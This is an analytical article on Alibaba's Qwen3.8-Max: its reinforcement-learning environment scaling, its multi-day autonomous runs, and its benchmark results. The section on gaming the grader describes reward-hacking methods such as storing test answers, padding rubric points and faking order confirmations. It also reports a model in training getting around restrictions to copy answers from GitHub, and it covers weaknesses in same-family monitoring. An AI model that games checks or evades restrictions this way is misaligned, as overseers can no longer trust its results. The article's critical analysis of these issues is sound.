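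Training may also change the model many times before a long attempt ends, so the result reflects choices that the current model might no longer make. Alibaba says the Qwen3.5 system limits how out of date these results can get and reduces the skew in the data, and that it made reinforcement learning three to five times as fast overall.

The same system includes router replay, a feature for mixture-of-experts models. Small rounding differences between the program that runs the attempts and the one that trains the model can lead a router to pick different experts for the same token. Training would then adjust experts that weren't used in the attempt. Router replay avoids this by reusing the original choices during training. Qwen3.8-Max has a router in every layer, so these mismatches could occur in many places, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed that it used the feature for this model.

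*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used a much simpler version of balancing. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on four environments at once, including shopping, coding and research, with an equal number of attempts from each. It also took attempts in the order they started, which presumably kept quick ones from crowding out slow ones. The model improved in all four environments over 200 updates, so equal shares can work, but the experiment doesn't show how much they help.

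Balancing tasks by difficulty is harder than balancing them by harness, because the harness can be read from a label, while difficulty depends on the model and changes during training. The model may solve a task in one of eight attempts at the start and in every attempt a week later. An online balancer could track recent success rates and re-sort the tasks as those rates change. Alibaba doesn't explain how its balancer measures difficulty or chooses the mix.

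### The rise from 0.474 to 0.725

Alibaba's main evidence for this approach is an internal index of the model's scores. According to The Decoder, the index rose from 0.474 to 0.725 during reinforcement learning. It peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly.

It is unclear what the index measures. Qwen's caption refers to "dozens of in-house/public work benchmarks" without listing them, and The Decoder's article mentions more than ten. Neither gives each benchmark's weight.

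The index doesn't seem to be a plain average of Qwen's published results. The nine general agent scores in the model card average at most 62 out of 100, and adding the ten coding scores on the same scale brings the average to at most 66. To reach 72.5, the index must include other, easier tests or convert the scores. An increase from 0.474 to 0.725 is a relative increase of 53%, but without knowing the scale, we can't say that the model completed 53% more work.

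A bigger problem is that the number of environments and the amount of compute grew together. Alibaba itself describes this as "jointly scaling" the two. The experiment would need four cases to separate their effects:

| | Less compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer environments | Start of the curve | Not reported |
| More environments | Not reported | End of the curve |

The published curve does not show how much of the gain came from the variety of environments. A run with 500 environments and the full amount of compute might also have reached 0.725, which would mean the extra environments added nothing, or it might have levelled off at 0.6, which would mean variety explains much of the gain.

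The chart also appears to show the model's scores during training, as both environments and compute increased. Scores normally rise during a successful training run, even when the tasks stay the same. The curve is therefore good evidence that Alibaba's reinforcement learning improved the model on these tests, but much weaker evidence that the number of environments caused the improvement.

The dip at the end may be noise, since small differences between test runs are common. Alternatively, the later environments may have been less useful, or the model may have begun to fit its graders too closely. Qwen describes the gains as steady and doesn't discuss the dip. It also hasn't said whether it released the version from the peak or a later one.

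### How environment scaling developed

The approach goes back at least to Qwen3.5. In that model's launch post, Alibaba Cloud attributes most of its post-training gains over Qwen3 to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says the team tried to make environments harder and more general rather than target particular benchmarks. The post includes an earlier scaling curve based on five agent benchmarks: BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool-Decathlon and MCP-Mark.

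That curve shows the model's average rank among its rivals, so it can't be compared with the 0.725. A rank also depends on which other models are compared. A model can rise three places after a small improvement if its competitors are close, and may not rise at all after a large one.

Qwen's GitHub page says the team scaled Qwen3.5's reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments", which is hard to reconcile with the peak of 4,000 environments for a later, larger model. The two figures probably measure different things. Alibaba Cloud's post says the system can accommodate "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments", which seems to describe the infrastructure's capacity. Thousands of copies of a single environment can also run at once.

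With Qwen3.7, in May 2026, Alibaba split each environment into three independent parts, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* lists as the task, the harness and the verifier (the grader). *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that, according to Alibaba, agent training usually ties the three together. Separating them let the team train the model on the same task with different tools and graders, so a trick that worked with only one combination would be rewarded less often.

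In the description of Qwen3.8-Max, the workspace replaces the verifier as one of the three parts, and grading moves into the shared reward system. This probably made the rewards more consistent. But if each task also has fewer independent graders, the model loses some of the protection that came from varying them. Alibaba doesn't say whether it still varies the graders for a given task.

Alibaba makes a stronger case for generalisation in its Qwen3.7 post than in the Qwen3.8-Max launch post. It says there that none of the environments in its test benchmarks had appeared in training, a claim it doesn't repeat alongside the new curve. It also found that gains on any subset of the benchmarks reliably predicted gains on the rest. If the model had only learned the quirks of a few tests, its gains should have been more uneven.

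This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that variety caused the gains. Agent benchmarks have a lot in common, so a model that makes fewer mistakes when calling tools, or abandons fewer tasks, will do better on nearly all of them. It could learn to do both from more training on a modest number of environments. In February and again in May, Alibaba promised further scaling results in an upcoming technical report. Those results could show whether variety caused the gains if they include runs with a fixed amount of compute.

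### When the model games the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may differ from what the developers want. If a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, training makes that behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Each part of Alibaba's reward system has its own weaknesses. A program can pass an execution check by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. A report can satisfy a rubric by mentioning every point without analysing any of them. A web page can pass an agentic check by showing a convincing confirmation for an order that was never placed. Combining the checks makes cheating harder because the same work has to pass all of them, but this helps only on tasks where more than one check applies.

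Alibaba has reported reward hacking in its training. During more than 80 hours of reinforcement learning experiments on software tasks, it used Qwen3.7-Max to search records of attempts for signs of cheating. In one pattern, the model in training tried to get around its restrictions and find the correct answers on GitHub. Qwen3.7-Max proposed rules for detecting such behaviour, looked for counterexamples and refined the rules. It produced 13 new rules and flagged 1,618 cases.

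This happened too often to be an occasional accident, but Alibaba doesn't give the total number of attempts. If there were 10,000, about one in six involved a flagged case, and if there were a million, fewer than one in 600 did. Alibaba says the monitor flagged cases accurately but doesn't estimate how many the monitor missed. Missed cases are more dangerous because training continues to reward them.

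Another weakness of using a Qwen model to monitor Qwen training is that the two models may have similar blind spots, so a trick that the monitor doesn't recognise as cheating could spread unnoticed. Alibaba used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for cheating in a test of how well Qwen3.7-Max could speed up code for graphics chips. A model from another developer may share fewer of those blind spots, but Alibaba doesn't mention using one during training.

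Cheating is also a concern when testing the finished model. NL2Repo-Bench asks a model to write an entire code repository from a description. The original may be available online, and downloading it would be easier than writing the code, so Qwen blocked commands that try to fetch the repository, such as "pip install" and "git clone", for both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max.

Blocking commands works for known shortcuts, but a model that can write and run its own code may find others. Alibaba's training environments make this harder to control because longer tasks and larger workspaces give the model more to try and the grader more to check. With a shared reward system, the team can fix a flaw once for all environments, but until someone finds it, the model can exploit it in every environment that uses that check.

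## How does it work on one task for days, and what came of it?

Alibaba's case for Qwen3.8-Max rests heavily on a set of long demonstrations, one of which ran for 16 days. Such a run involves hundreds or thousands of tool calls. Each call adds text, so the outcome depends partly on what the harness keeps.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

By default, Qwen turns on a setting called preserve_thinking for all kinds of work. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, which many harnesses delete to save space.

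Suppose some of an online shop's invoices are a cent too high and the model has to find out why. It looks through the invoices, finds that every wrong one includes a discount, and reasons that either the tax function or the discount function probably rounds twice. It decides to check the tax function first because it is shorter, and calls a tool to open tax.py, which turns out to be fine.

If the harness has kept the reasoning, the obvious next step is to open the discount function. If it has deleted the reasoning, the context contains only the request, the invoices, the command and the contents of tax.py. It no longer includes the model's findings that the wrong invoices all had discounts and that there was a second possible cause. The model has to work these out again, which uses more tokens, and it may reach a different conclusion and spend an hour on the currency conversion instead.

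Keeping everything also has drawbacks. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per step, 500 steps take up half of the million-token window. Mistakes also stay in the context, so a model that wrongly cleared tax.py early on is likely to rely on that conclusion later. Qwen's model card doesn't compare results with the setting on and off, so it's unclear how much difference the setting makes.

### How long to think, and how often

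A second setting, reasoning_effort, controls how much the model reasons before it acts. It can be set to low, medium or xhigh. The default is xhigh, which Qwen intends for complex tasks.

Long reasoning can be very wasteful on simple tasks. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At xhigh, the model took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of output. Qwen3.8-Max may behave differently, but an agent that reasoned this much at each of 500 steps would write about 11 million tokens of reasoning.

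The number of steps matters even more than their length. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model took 64 steps per task on a set of work-related tasks, while Qwen3.7-Max took 14. Input tokens grew 15-fold because the test resends the whole conversation at every step.

A short calculation shows why. If each step adds k tokens, the total input over n steps is

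k × n(n + 1)/2

which gives 105k for 14 steps and 2,080k for 64. That is 20 times as much input for 4.6 times as many steps. The measured ratio is lower, probably because every conversation also starts with a fixed set of instructions. Providers soften the cost by storing the computation for text they have already processed and charging less for it.

The long output limits help with the same kind of work, since a single step may have to produce a whole report or program. Qwen often set them lower than it recommends to users. For example, it capped each response at 32,768 tokens in two of its in-house coding tests.

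### Why days of work don't fit in the context

Alibaba published approximate step counts for three of its runs. Dividing a million tokens by each count gives the average length at which the run would fill the window:

| Run | Interactions | Tokens available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About 500 | 2,000 |
| Paper reproduction | More than 1,100 | 900 |
| Online shop simulation | More than 2,000 | 500 |

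Each interaction includes the model's reasoning, its command and the result. Reading a 300-line file can take 3,000 tokens, so the chip run might just have fitted, but the other two runs would have fitted only if their interactions were unusually short.

When the context window fills up, the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which loses details either way. An agent that works for days therefore needs records outside the context. It can keep code in files, open tasks in a list of issues and results in a log. A log line such as "run 14: lower learning rate, worse than run 12" is still useful three days later, when the text that led to it has left the context. The records also survive a crash, and other agents can read them.

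Alibaba's suggested settings for Codex, in Tabbit's translation of the launch post, leave a 5% margin at the end of the context window and set a truncation limit of 10,000 bytes. If this limit applies to tool results, as it normally does in Codex, the model sees only part of a long log and has to search the file for what it needs.

External checks matter as much as external memory. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake that the model doesn't detect, the chance of completing 1,100 steps without one is 0.999¹¹⁰⁰, or 33%. If tests catch nine out of ten such mistakes in time, the chance of finishing without an uncaught mistake rises to 90%. Alibaba gave the model some way to test its work in all of its long runs.

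### Sending out sub-agents

The model can also split a large task among several copies of itself. In what Alibaba calls a dynamic workflow, the main agent writes a program that starts sub-agents, gives each a narrow assignment and collects the results. Each sub-agent has its own context window. If 300 of them used 100,000 tokens each, they would process 30 million in total, but the main agent would need to read only their short reports.

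Alibaba demonstrated this with a search for investment factors, which are measurable properties of shares that may help predict their returns. The model started from short descriptions of six categories, such as momentum and value, and split each into 50 research directions. It launched about 330 sub-agents, which ran about 6,000 backtests (simulations of how a strategy would have performed on past data). The selected factors had excess Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of 0.64 to 1.48.

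A search this wide will find factors that look impressive by chance, even if all of them are worthless. Over ten years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless factor varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The best of 300 independent worthless factors would score about 0.9 on average, and the best of 6,000 about 1.2. The results would be much stronger evidence if Alibaba had measured them on data it kept out of the search, but the launch post doesn't mention such a test for this experiment.

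The model did use separate validation data in a related task, where a single agent developed a strategy for switching between exchange-traded funds. When results kept improving on the design period but worsened on the validation period, the agent identified overfitting and removed redundant factors.

### Sixteen days on oh-my-cli

For the longest run, the team asked the model to create oh-my-cli from an empty project. The program is itself an agent harness, which the model was meant to keep improving. It organised the work as a loop:

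1. A request from a user, an idea from another project or a fault found in self-testing becomes an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site.
2. A dispatcher passes the issue to an agent. The status changes from "ready" to "leased" to "active", which presumably stops two agents from taking the same issue.
3. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the main version.
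4. Automatic checks build the program and test it, both in parts and as a whole. If everything passes, the loop merges the change.
5. A monitor and a watchdog look for failed or stalled work and send it back for repair.

This design keeps almost all of the project's state outside the context window, so an agent that starts with an empty window can read the issue, the code and the failed test and continue the work.

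By 30 July 2026, after about 16 days, the repository had 265 commits (saved sets of changes), 127 pull requests and 151 issues. The program's new features included a desktop version and the ability to resume and replay earlier sessions. Alibaba says no human intervened, although users and developers supplied some of the requests.

The counts show that the loop kept running, which is an achievement, but they are weak evidence of quality. A commit can add a major feature or correct a spelling mistake, and a bug that the model introduces and later fixes raises all three numbers. Better measures would be how many merged changes needed a later repair and how many people use the program for real work.

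Blanco (2026), in *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos*, calls the public repository the most verifiable evidence of the model's unsupervised work. Anyone can read the code and its history, but there doesn't seem to be a detailed outside review of either, and the automatic checks are only a partial substitute. The project started out empty, so the model presumably wrote many of the tests as well as the code, and the same misreading of a request could affect both.

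### Reproducing a paper and trying to beat it

In the second run, the model got a research paper and a set of GPUs, but no code. The paper, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, proposes a way to choose training examples when there are more than the budget allows. The method keeps those with many difficult decision points, where a model's next step is uncertain.

The model worked for about 125 hours, wrote 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 rounds of training. In the first 37 hours, it built the training and evaluation programs and reproduced the paper's six main findings by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small model, on different selections of data. In the remaining 88 hours, it tested 18 ideas of its own over four rounds, using each round's results to choose what to try next. Its best method scored 2.7 points higher than the paper's on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition.

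AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the 2.7-point gain is 0.8 of a problem. A single attempt can't produce that difference, so the scores must be averages over several attempts. Averaging reduces the noise, but even with 16 attempts at each problem, chance in the answers alone can cause a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. Retraining the same model with a different random order adds more variation.

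Trying many ideas makes this worse, because the best result is likely to be a lucky one. If none of the 18 ideas had an effect and each score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would still be 2.7 points ahead on average. The reported gain is about what chance would produce under ordinary assumptions.

Most of the 18 ideas probably got only one run, because the 33 training rounds also had to cover the reproduction.

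The gain may not have been luck. The later ideas built on earlier results, and the launch post may leave out further tests. A simple and convincing check would be to run training several times with both the winning method and the original, then compare the results on problems not used in the search, such as those from AIME 2025.

The reproduction is stronger evidence. If the "+7.7%" in the launch post means points, selecting data by the paper's method beat random selection by 7.7 points, or more than two problems. The model also had a fixed target instead of 18 chances to find something. But it knew which findings to expect and could have kept adjusting its code until they appeared.

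According to Blanco, Alibaba announced in September that Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 automated cycles of training and post-training in more than a month, and credited them with improving Qwen3.8-Max itself. The number is the same as in the August experiment, but that experiment took five days and trained a much smaller model. These may be two separate projects, or one of the accounts may have mixed them up. Blanco notes that nobody outside Alibaba has verified the automated process.

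### Forty-five entries in a contest

In the third run, the model had 24 hours to work on a contest on Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's competition platform. Entrants had to read customer-service conversations, including screenshots, and identify what each customer wanted.

Qwen3.8-Max fine-tuned several Chinese language models for the text and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the images, then combined their predictions by weighted voting. If a model with weight 0.5 predicts "refund" and two others with weights of 0.3 each predict "late delivery", "late delivery" wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Qwen3.8-Max set the weights by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to test on. It then adjusted the system after each of 45 submissions.

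Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.853, which cut the error rate from 40% to 14.7%. That improvement is too large to be luck. The last few gains are less certain, because 45 rounds of feedback let an entrant fit the quirks of the test, and Alibaba doesn't say whether the final score came from new examples. Human entrants in such contests also adjust to their scores, but they may do so fewer than 45 times.

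The result beat 458 of 526 human teams. Alibaba says in its launch statement that the model "outperformed human participants", though 68 teams did as well or better. The result is still strong for one day's work, but the competition was part of a 2025 conference, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of good solutions. Alibaba also doesn't say in its launch post whether the model could search the internet.

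### From 8,298 gates to 678

In the chip-design run, the model had to design a small circuit for calculations used in RSA encryption, with as few logic gates as possible. It started with a task description, an empty circuit skeleton and a script that checked correctness and counted gates. It had 71 designs evaluated over about 500 interactions.

| Interactions | Main change | Gates | Share of total saving |
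|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 22 | Replace the divider | 8,298 → 2,010 | 82.5% |
| 35–48 | Remove a redundant stage, narrow a register | 2,010 → 1,304 | 9.3% |
| 60–113 | Remove registers, reuse a subtractor | 1,304 → 907 | 5.2% |
| 170–252 | Merge three modules | 907 → 765 | 1.9% |
| 443–500 | Refine individual gates | 765 → 678 | 1.1% |

The first change replaced a large divider, which computed a remainder in one step, with a small circuit that repeatedly shifts and subtracts. For example, to find the remainder of 13 divided by 5, it shifts 5 left one binary place to get 10 and subtracts that from 13. The result, 3, is smaller than 5, so it is the remainder. Reusing one subtractor takes far fewer gates than building a circuit that does the whole calculation at once.

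It also takes more clock cycles, so a customer who cared about speed might prefer a larger circuit. The task scored only the number of gates, which let the model use more cycles to save gates without a penalty. Alibaba reports that the final design runs at 500 MHz, while the first had serious timing problems, but it doesn't say how many cycles each needs for an answer.

Most of the reduction in gates came early because the first design was so inefficient. The 92% reduction is measured from the model's own first working attempt, which had 8,298 gates, not from an existing product, so it partly reflects that inefficiency. The later reduction was still substantial, cutting the count by a further two thirds, from 2,010 gates to 678. The last improvements came after about 190 interactions without a listed milestone, so the model kept searching when progress was slow.

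The model laid out both designs with the open-source program OpenROAD to check that the savings carried over to a physical chip. The area shrank by 81%, from 106 × 106 to 46 × 46 micrometres. Alibaba says 678 gates was the best result of all the models that took part, but the text of its post doesn't name the others.

The circuit handles only 16-bit numbers, while RSA in real use usually needs at least 2,048 bits. The evidence that it works correctly comes from random tests, which can miss a rare error because three 16-bit inputs have about 280 trillion combinations. Removing logic that seems redundant is the kind of change that could introduce such an error.

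Blanco reports a second chip experiment from September, in which the model made more than 10,000 calls to design tools in 60 hours and reduced a chip's area by 42%.

### A year of running online shops

E-Commerce Bench simulates 365 days of running several online shops, using data from Alibaba's own marketplaces. The model starts with 100,000 yuan and has to choose products, negotiate with nearly 600 suppliers, set prices and handle returns. About a quarter of the suppliers (152) are frauds. The score is the cash left at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

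Qwen3.8-Max finished with 416,252 yuan, 38% more than GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which works out to about 302,000 yuan for GLM 5.2. Qwen3.7-Max had about 165,000. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max led because it invested heavily early in the year and bargained better, pushing the same supplier's prices down over repeated negotiations and applying what it had learned to similar products. The model learns this from its context and any notes it keeps, without further training.

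Modest differences in monthly growth lead to large differences in final cash, because profits earn further profits. Growing to 4.16 times the starting amount takes average growth of 12.6% a month, and GLM 5.2's result takes 9.6%. The three-point gap is a real advantage if it is repeatable. But early investment also raises the risk of a bad year, and the launch post doesn't give the number of runs or the spread of results. It also doesn't list all the competitors, so it is unclear whether the strongest American models took part.

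### What Alibaba left out

Alibaba doesn't say how many runs it started or how it chose the ones it described, so the published successes show that the model can do these tasks but not how often it does. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The office examples in the launch post have the same problem. In one, the model marked 1,284 relevant clauses in hundreds of legal documents within an hour. A lawyer would need to know how many clauses it missed and how many it marked wrongly, but the post gives neither figure.

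Alibaba doesn't give the cost either. The tokens may have been fairly cheap. If each of the 500 interactions in the chip run added 1,500 tokens and the harness sent the whole history again each time, the model would have processed about 188 million input tokens. At the prices The Decoder reports, these would cost $47 if they were all billed as stored text, at $0.25 per million, or $376 at the full rate of $2. Both figures are rough guesses because the 1,500 tokens per interaction is an assumption. In the paper reproduction, the 33 rounds of GPU training probably cost much more than the model's own tokens.

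"No human intervention" also leaves out the preparation, in which people chose the paper, supplied the GPUs, wrote the chip-scoring script and built the shop simulator. Such preparation can greatly affect the results. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) added a loop of planning, coding and testing around three existing combinations of model and harness, none of which used a Qwen model. After three rounds, scores on software tasks had risen by 52% on average, with no change to the models. The same method later ran for several days and more than 70 rounds to develop a playable first-person shooter.

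So a multi-day run depends partly on the system around the model. To separate the model's contribution from the system's, Alibaba would have to run other models in the same set-up. It reports such comparisons for the chip and the shops, but not for oh-my-cli, the paper or the contest.

### Outside tests of long tasks

The best-known outside measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is not how long a model can run. A slow model might take 100 hours to complete a task that takes a person 10 hours.

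Run time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty, even when comparing Qwen models. AIMLAPI's *Qwen3.7-Max and the 35-Hour Question* describes an earlier demonstration where Qwen3.7-Max made 1,158 tool calls in 35 hours. Qwen3.8-Max performed about as many operations in its 125-hour paper reproduction. The longer run probably included a lot of waiting for training to finish.

METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones, so it counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the factor search, with its 300 research directions, would count as short tasks done in parallel. The 16 days on oh-my-cli are harder to classify, because many issues could be solved separately but all the changes had to work together. The chip design is closest to what METR means by a long task, because each change depended on the ones before it.

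METR doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for Qwen3.8-Max. The last Qwen models in its update list date from June 2025, though it published new results for other models in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. A comparable figure for Qwen3.8-Max would be a better measure of its ability than the length of its demonstrations, because METR runs every task six times and counts the failures.

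Nearly all of Alibaba's long runs had a number to improve, such as gates, accuracy or yuan, and current models are strongest at this kind of checkable work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

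Qwen's benchmark scores don't measure work that lasts for days either. The longest time limit given in the notes to its coding and agent results is 12 hours per run, for PaperBench, and several other tests had limits of five to eight hours.

One smaller outside trial did look at open-ended work. In *我们用 Qwen 3.8-Max 做了一个 AI 大模型宇宙*, a journalist at the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 asked the model to build an interactive 3D website showing the history of language models as a set of galaxies. The model produced a working site with six galaxies, 28 models, a search function and a timeline, but labels overlapped, small white squares floated in the scene and clicking on the main spheres did nothing.

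The journalist then gave the same code to Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 and asked both to improve it. GPT-5.6 finished in 37 minutes with a plainer result. Qwen3.8-Max put much more work into surfaces, lighting and camera movement, but it couldn't tell when it was done and kept going until the account's usage quota ran out. This was one project by one tester, and each model used its own developer's harness. Still, the result suggests a weakness that some of Alibaba's demonstrations would have hidden. A website has no obvious stopping point, whereas the contest ended after 24 hours and the simulation ended on day 365.

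## How well does it score, and who measured it?

Alibaba published 31 text and agent results for Qwen3.8-Max, next to scores for its predecessor and three American models. These are eleven of them, from Qwen's model card:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 86.6 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
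| SWE-bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 67.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 56.6 | 21.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench (code for research papers) | 93.0 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 53.4 | 31.3 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tasks with many tools) | 72.5 | 49.7 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts online) | 81.9 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | – |
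| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 82.8 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 52.4 | – | 55.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.6 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

Qwen3.8-Max has the best score on six of the 31 tests: PaperBench, WideSearch, IFBench, HealthBench, PLawBench (legal work) and PRBench-Finance. It ties for first on PRBench-Legal.

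On the card, Qwen3.8-Max beats Opus 4.8 on 20 tests and loses on 10. It is about even with GPT-5.6 Sol, with 13 wins and 14 losses. Fable 5 beats it on 17 of the 26 tests for which Alibaba gives both scores. Alibaba's claim in July that the model was second only to Fable 5 was therefore close to right among these rivals. But the card leaves out Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which both finished ahead of Qwen3.8-Max in some outside tests in August.

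The largest gap to Opus 4.8 is on NL2Repo-Bench, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 55.9 and Opus 69.4. The benchmark tests writing a whole repository, which is fairly close to what Qwen3.8-Max did in its 16 days on oh-my-cli.

### Where the new generation improved

Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Qwen3.7-Max on all 31 tests, but the gains varied widely by type of test. Scores rose by an average of 19 points on the ten coding tests scored out of 100, 12 points on the nine general agent tests and 6 points on the ten tests of general capabilities. The DeepSWE score rose from 21.6 to 56.6 and the PaperBench score from 64.8 to 93.0, while the GPQA Diamond score barely changed.

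GPQA Diamond is weak evidence by itself because all five models score between 92.0 and 94.1, which leaves little room to improve. Humanity's Last Exam is more informative because a model can do much better on it than Qwen does, as Fable 5's score of 53.3 shows. Qwen gained only 2.2 points on it without tools and 2.7 with them.

Gains also varied across the general tests. They averaged almost 10 points on five sets of professional questions in health, law, finance and other fields. Several of these tests score a written answer against a list of criteria, much as Alibaba's rubric grading did during reinforcement learning. Scores hardly improved on tests whose questions have one short correct answer, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

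This pattern suggests that most of the effort went into reinforcement learning on agent tasks and professional work, and much less into factual knowledge or academic reasoning. That fits what Alibaba has said about the training. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from size, because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3.7-Max's parameter count. Some of the gain may also come from practice with particular harnesses, since Alibaba ran most of its coding tests in Claude Code.

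### How the test conditions affect the comparison

The model's lead on PaperBench is the most impressive of the six, but Alibaba used an easier version of the test. The full version gives a model a machine-learning paper and checks whether the code it writes runs and reproduces the results. The easier version, Code-Dev, grades the code without running it, so a program that crashes when it loads its data could still score well. The score of 93.0 therefore doesn't mean the model reproduced 93% of the findings. The model's 125-hour experiment is better evidence that it can get such code to work, though it covered only one paper.

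Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for PaperBench. Any bias toward models from its own family would have helped Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so such bias can't explain Qwen's lead.

Alibaba corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks it considered faulty and ran every model on the corrected version, so the SWE-bench Pro scores in the table are comparable with each other but not with those published elsewhere.

On Terminal Bench 2.1, Alibaba averaged ten runs of Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code and compared the result with each rival's best published score in any harness. The comparison depends on which published scores Alibaba found, though the method seems generous to the rivals. Alibaba's card lists Fable 5 at 84.6, but Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists it at 88.0, which would put it ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. The two cards differ more on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where GPT-5.6 Sol has 58.0 in Alibaba's card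 and 64.5 in Z.ai's, though both list Qwen3.8-Max at 56.2.

Some tests also used different harnesses for different models. On WideSearch, Alibaba ran its own models in Qwen-Agent and the others in Claude Code. Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 by only 0.7 points there, so the harness could easily account for the lead. On SkillsBench, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and Qwen's in OpenCode. This may well be fairer than running every model in the same harness, but the results reflect the harness as well as the model.

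At least five of the 31 tests are Alibaba's own: QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench, QwenReactBench, QwenSVGBench and CoWorkBench. Qwen3.8-Max doesn't come first on any of them, and Fable 5 beats it on four. Qwen3.8-Max beats GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the five, but on only nine of the other 23 tests for which both have scores. One possible reason is that three of the in-house tests use Claude Code, while OpenAI's models usually work in Codex.

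After these adjustments, Qwen3.8-Max's lead looks safest on IFBench, where it scores 10 points above the best rival. Qwen3.7-Max already led that test, so the strength isn't new. The lead is 2.5 points on PRBench-Finance and 4.9 on HealthBench, though Alibaba gives no HealthBench score for Fable 5. On PLawBench, where a Gemini model grades the answers, the lead is 0.9 points.

### What Artificial Analysis found in August

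Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines them into an Intelligence Index. At launch, according to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max and one less than Kimi K3. Later in August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported these figures:

| Model | Index, later in August 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
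| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 57 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 |

Qwen3.8-Max's score rose from 56 to 58, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because the scores of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max also rose. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth overall and second among models with downloadable weights. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, then scored 60 and overtook it.

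A task cost about twice as much with Qwen3.8-Max as with Qwen3.7-Max because the newer model took many more steps, even though Alibaba had cut its prices per token. Kimi K3 scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max and cost about a quarter less.

The strongest outside result was on GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks in pairs and turns the outcomes into an Elo rating, as in chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, the usual formula for how often it should win is

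P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739, which is 468 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, so it should beat the older model in about 94% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,846 and should beat Qwen3.8-Max 65% of the time. Fable 5 scored nearly the same as Qwen3.8-Max, at 1,743. Qwen3.8-Max came first on τ³-Banking, which simulates customers' requests to a bank, although it completed only 51.3% of them.

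The model scored lower on two tests. It lost 2 points on AA-LCR, which tests whether it can combine information from very long texts, even though it improved on both of Alibaba's long-text tests. It also lost 10 points on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers.

Qwen3.8-Max scored lower than Qwen3.7-Max on AA-Omniscience because it guessed more often. Both models answered about 31% of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%. This rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Out of 100 questions, Qwen3.7-Max would give about 16 wrong answers and Qwen3.8-Max about 28.

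This matters most for long tasks, where a wrong guess stays in the context. Alibaba hasn't explained the change, but reinforcement learning can cause it if graders give no credit for "I don't know" and some credit for a lucky guess, because guessing then always has the higher expected score. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether its graders work this way.

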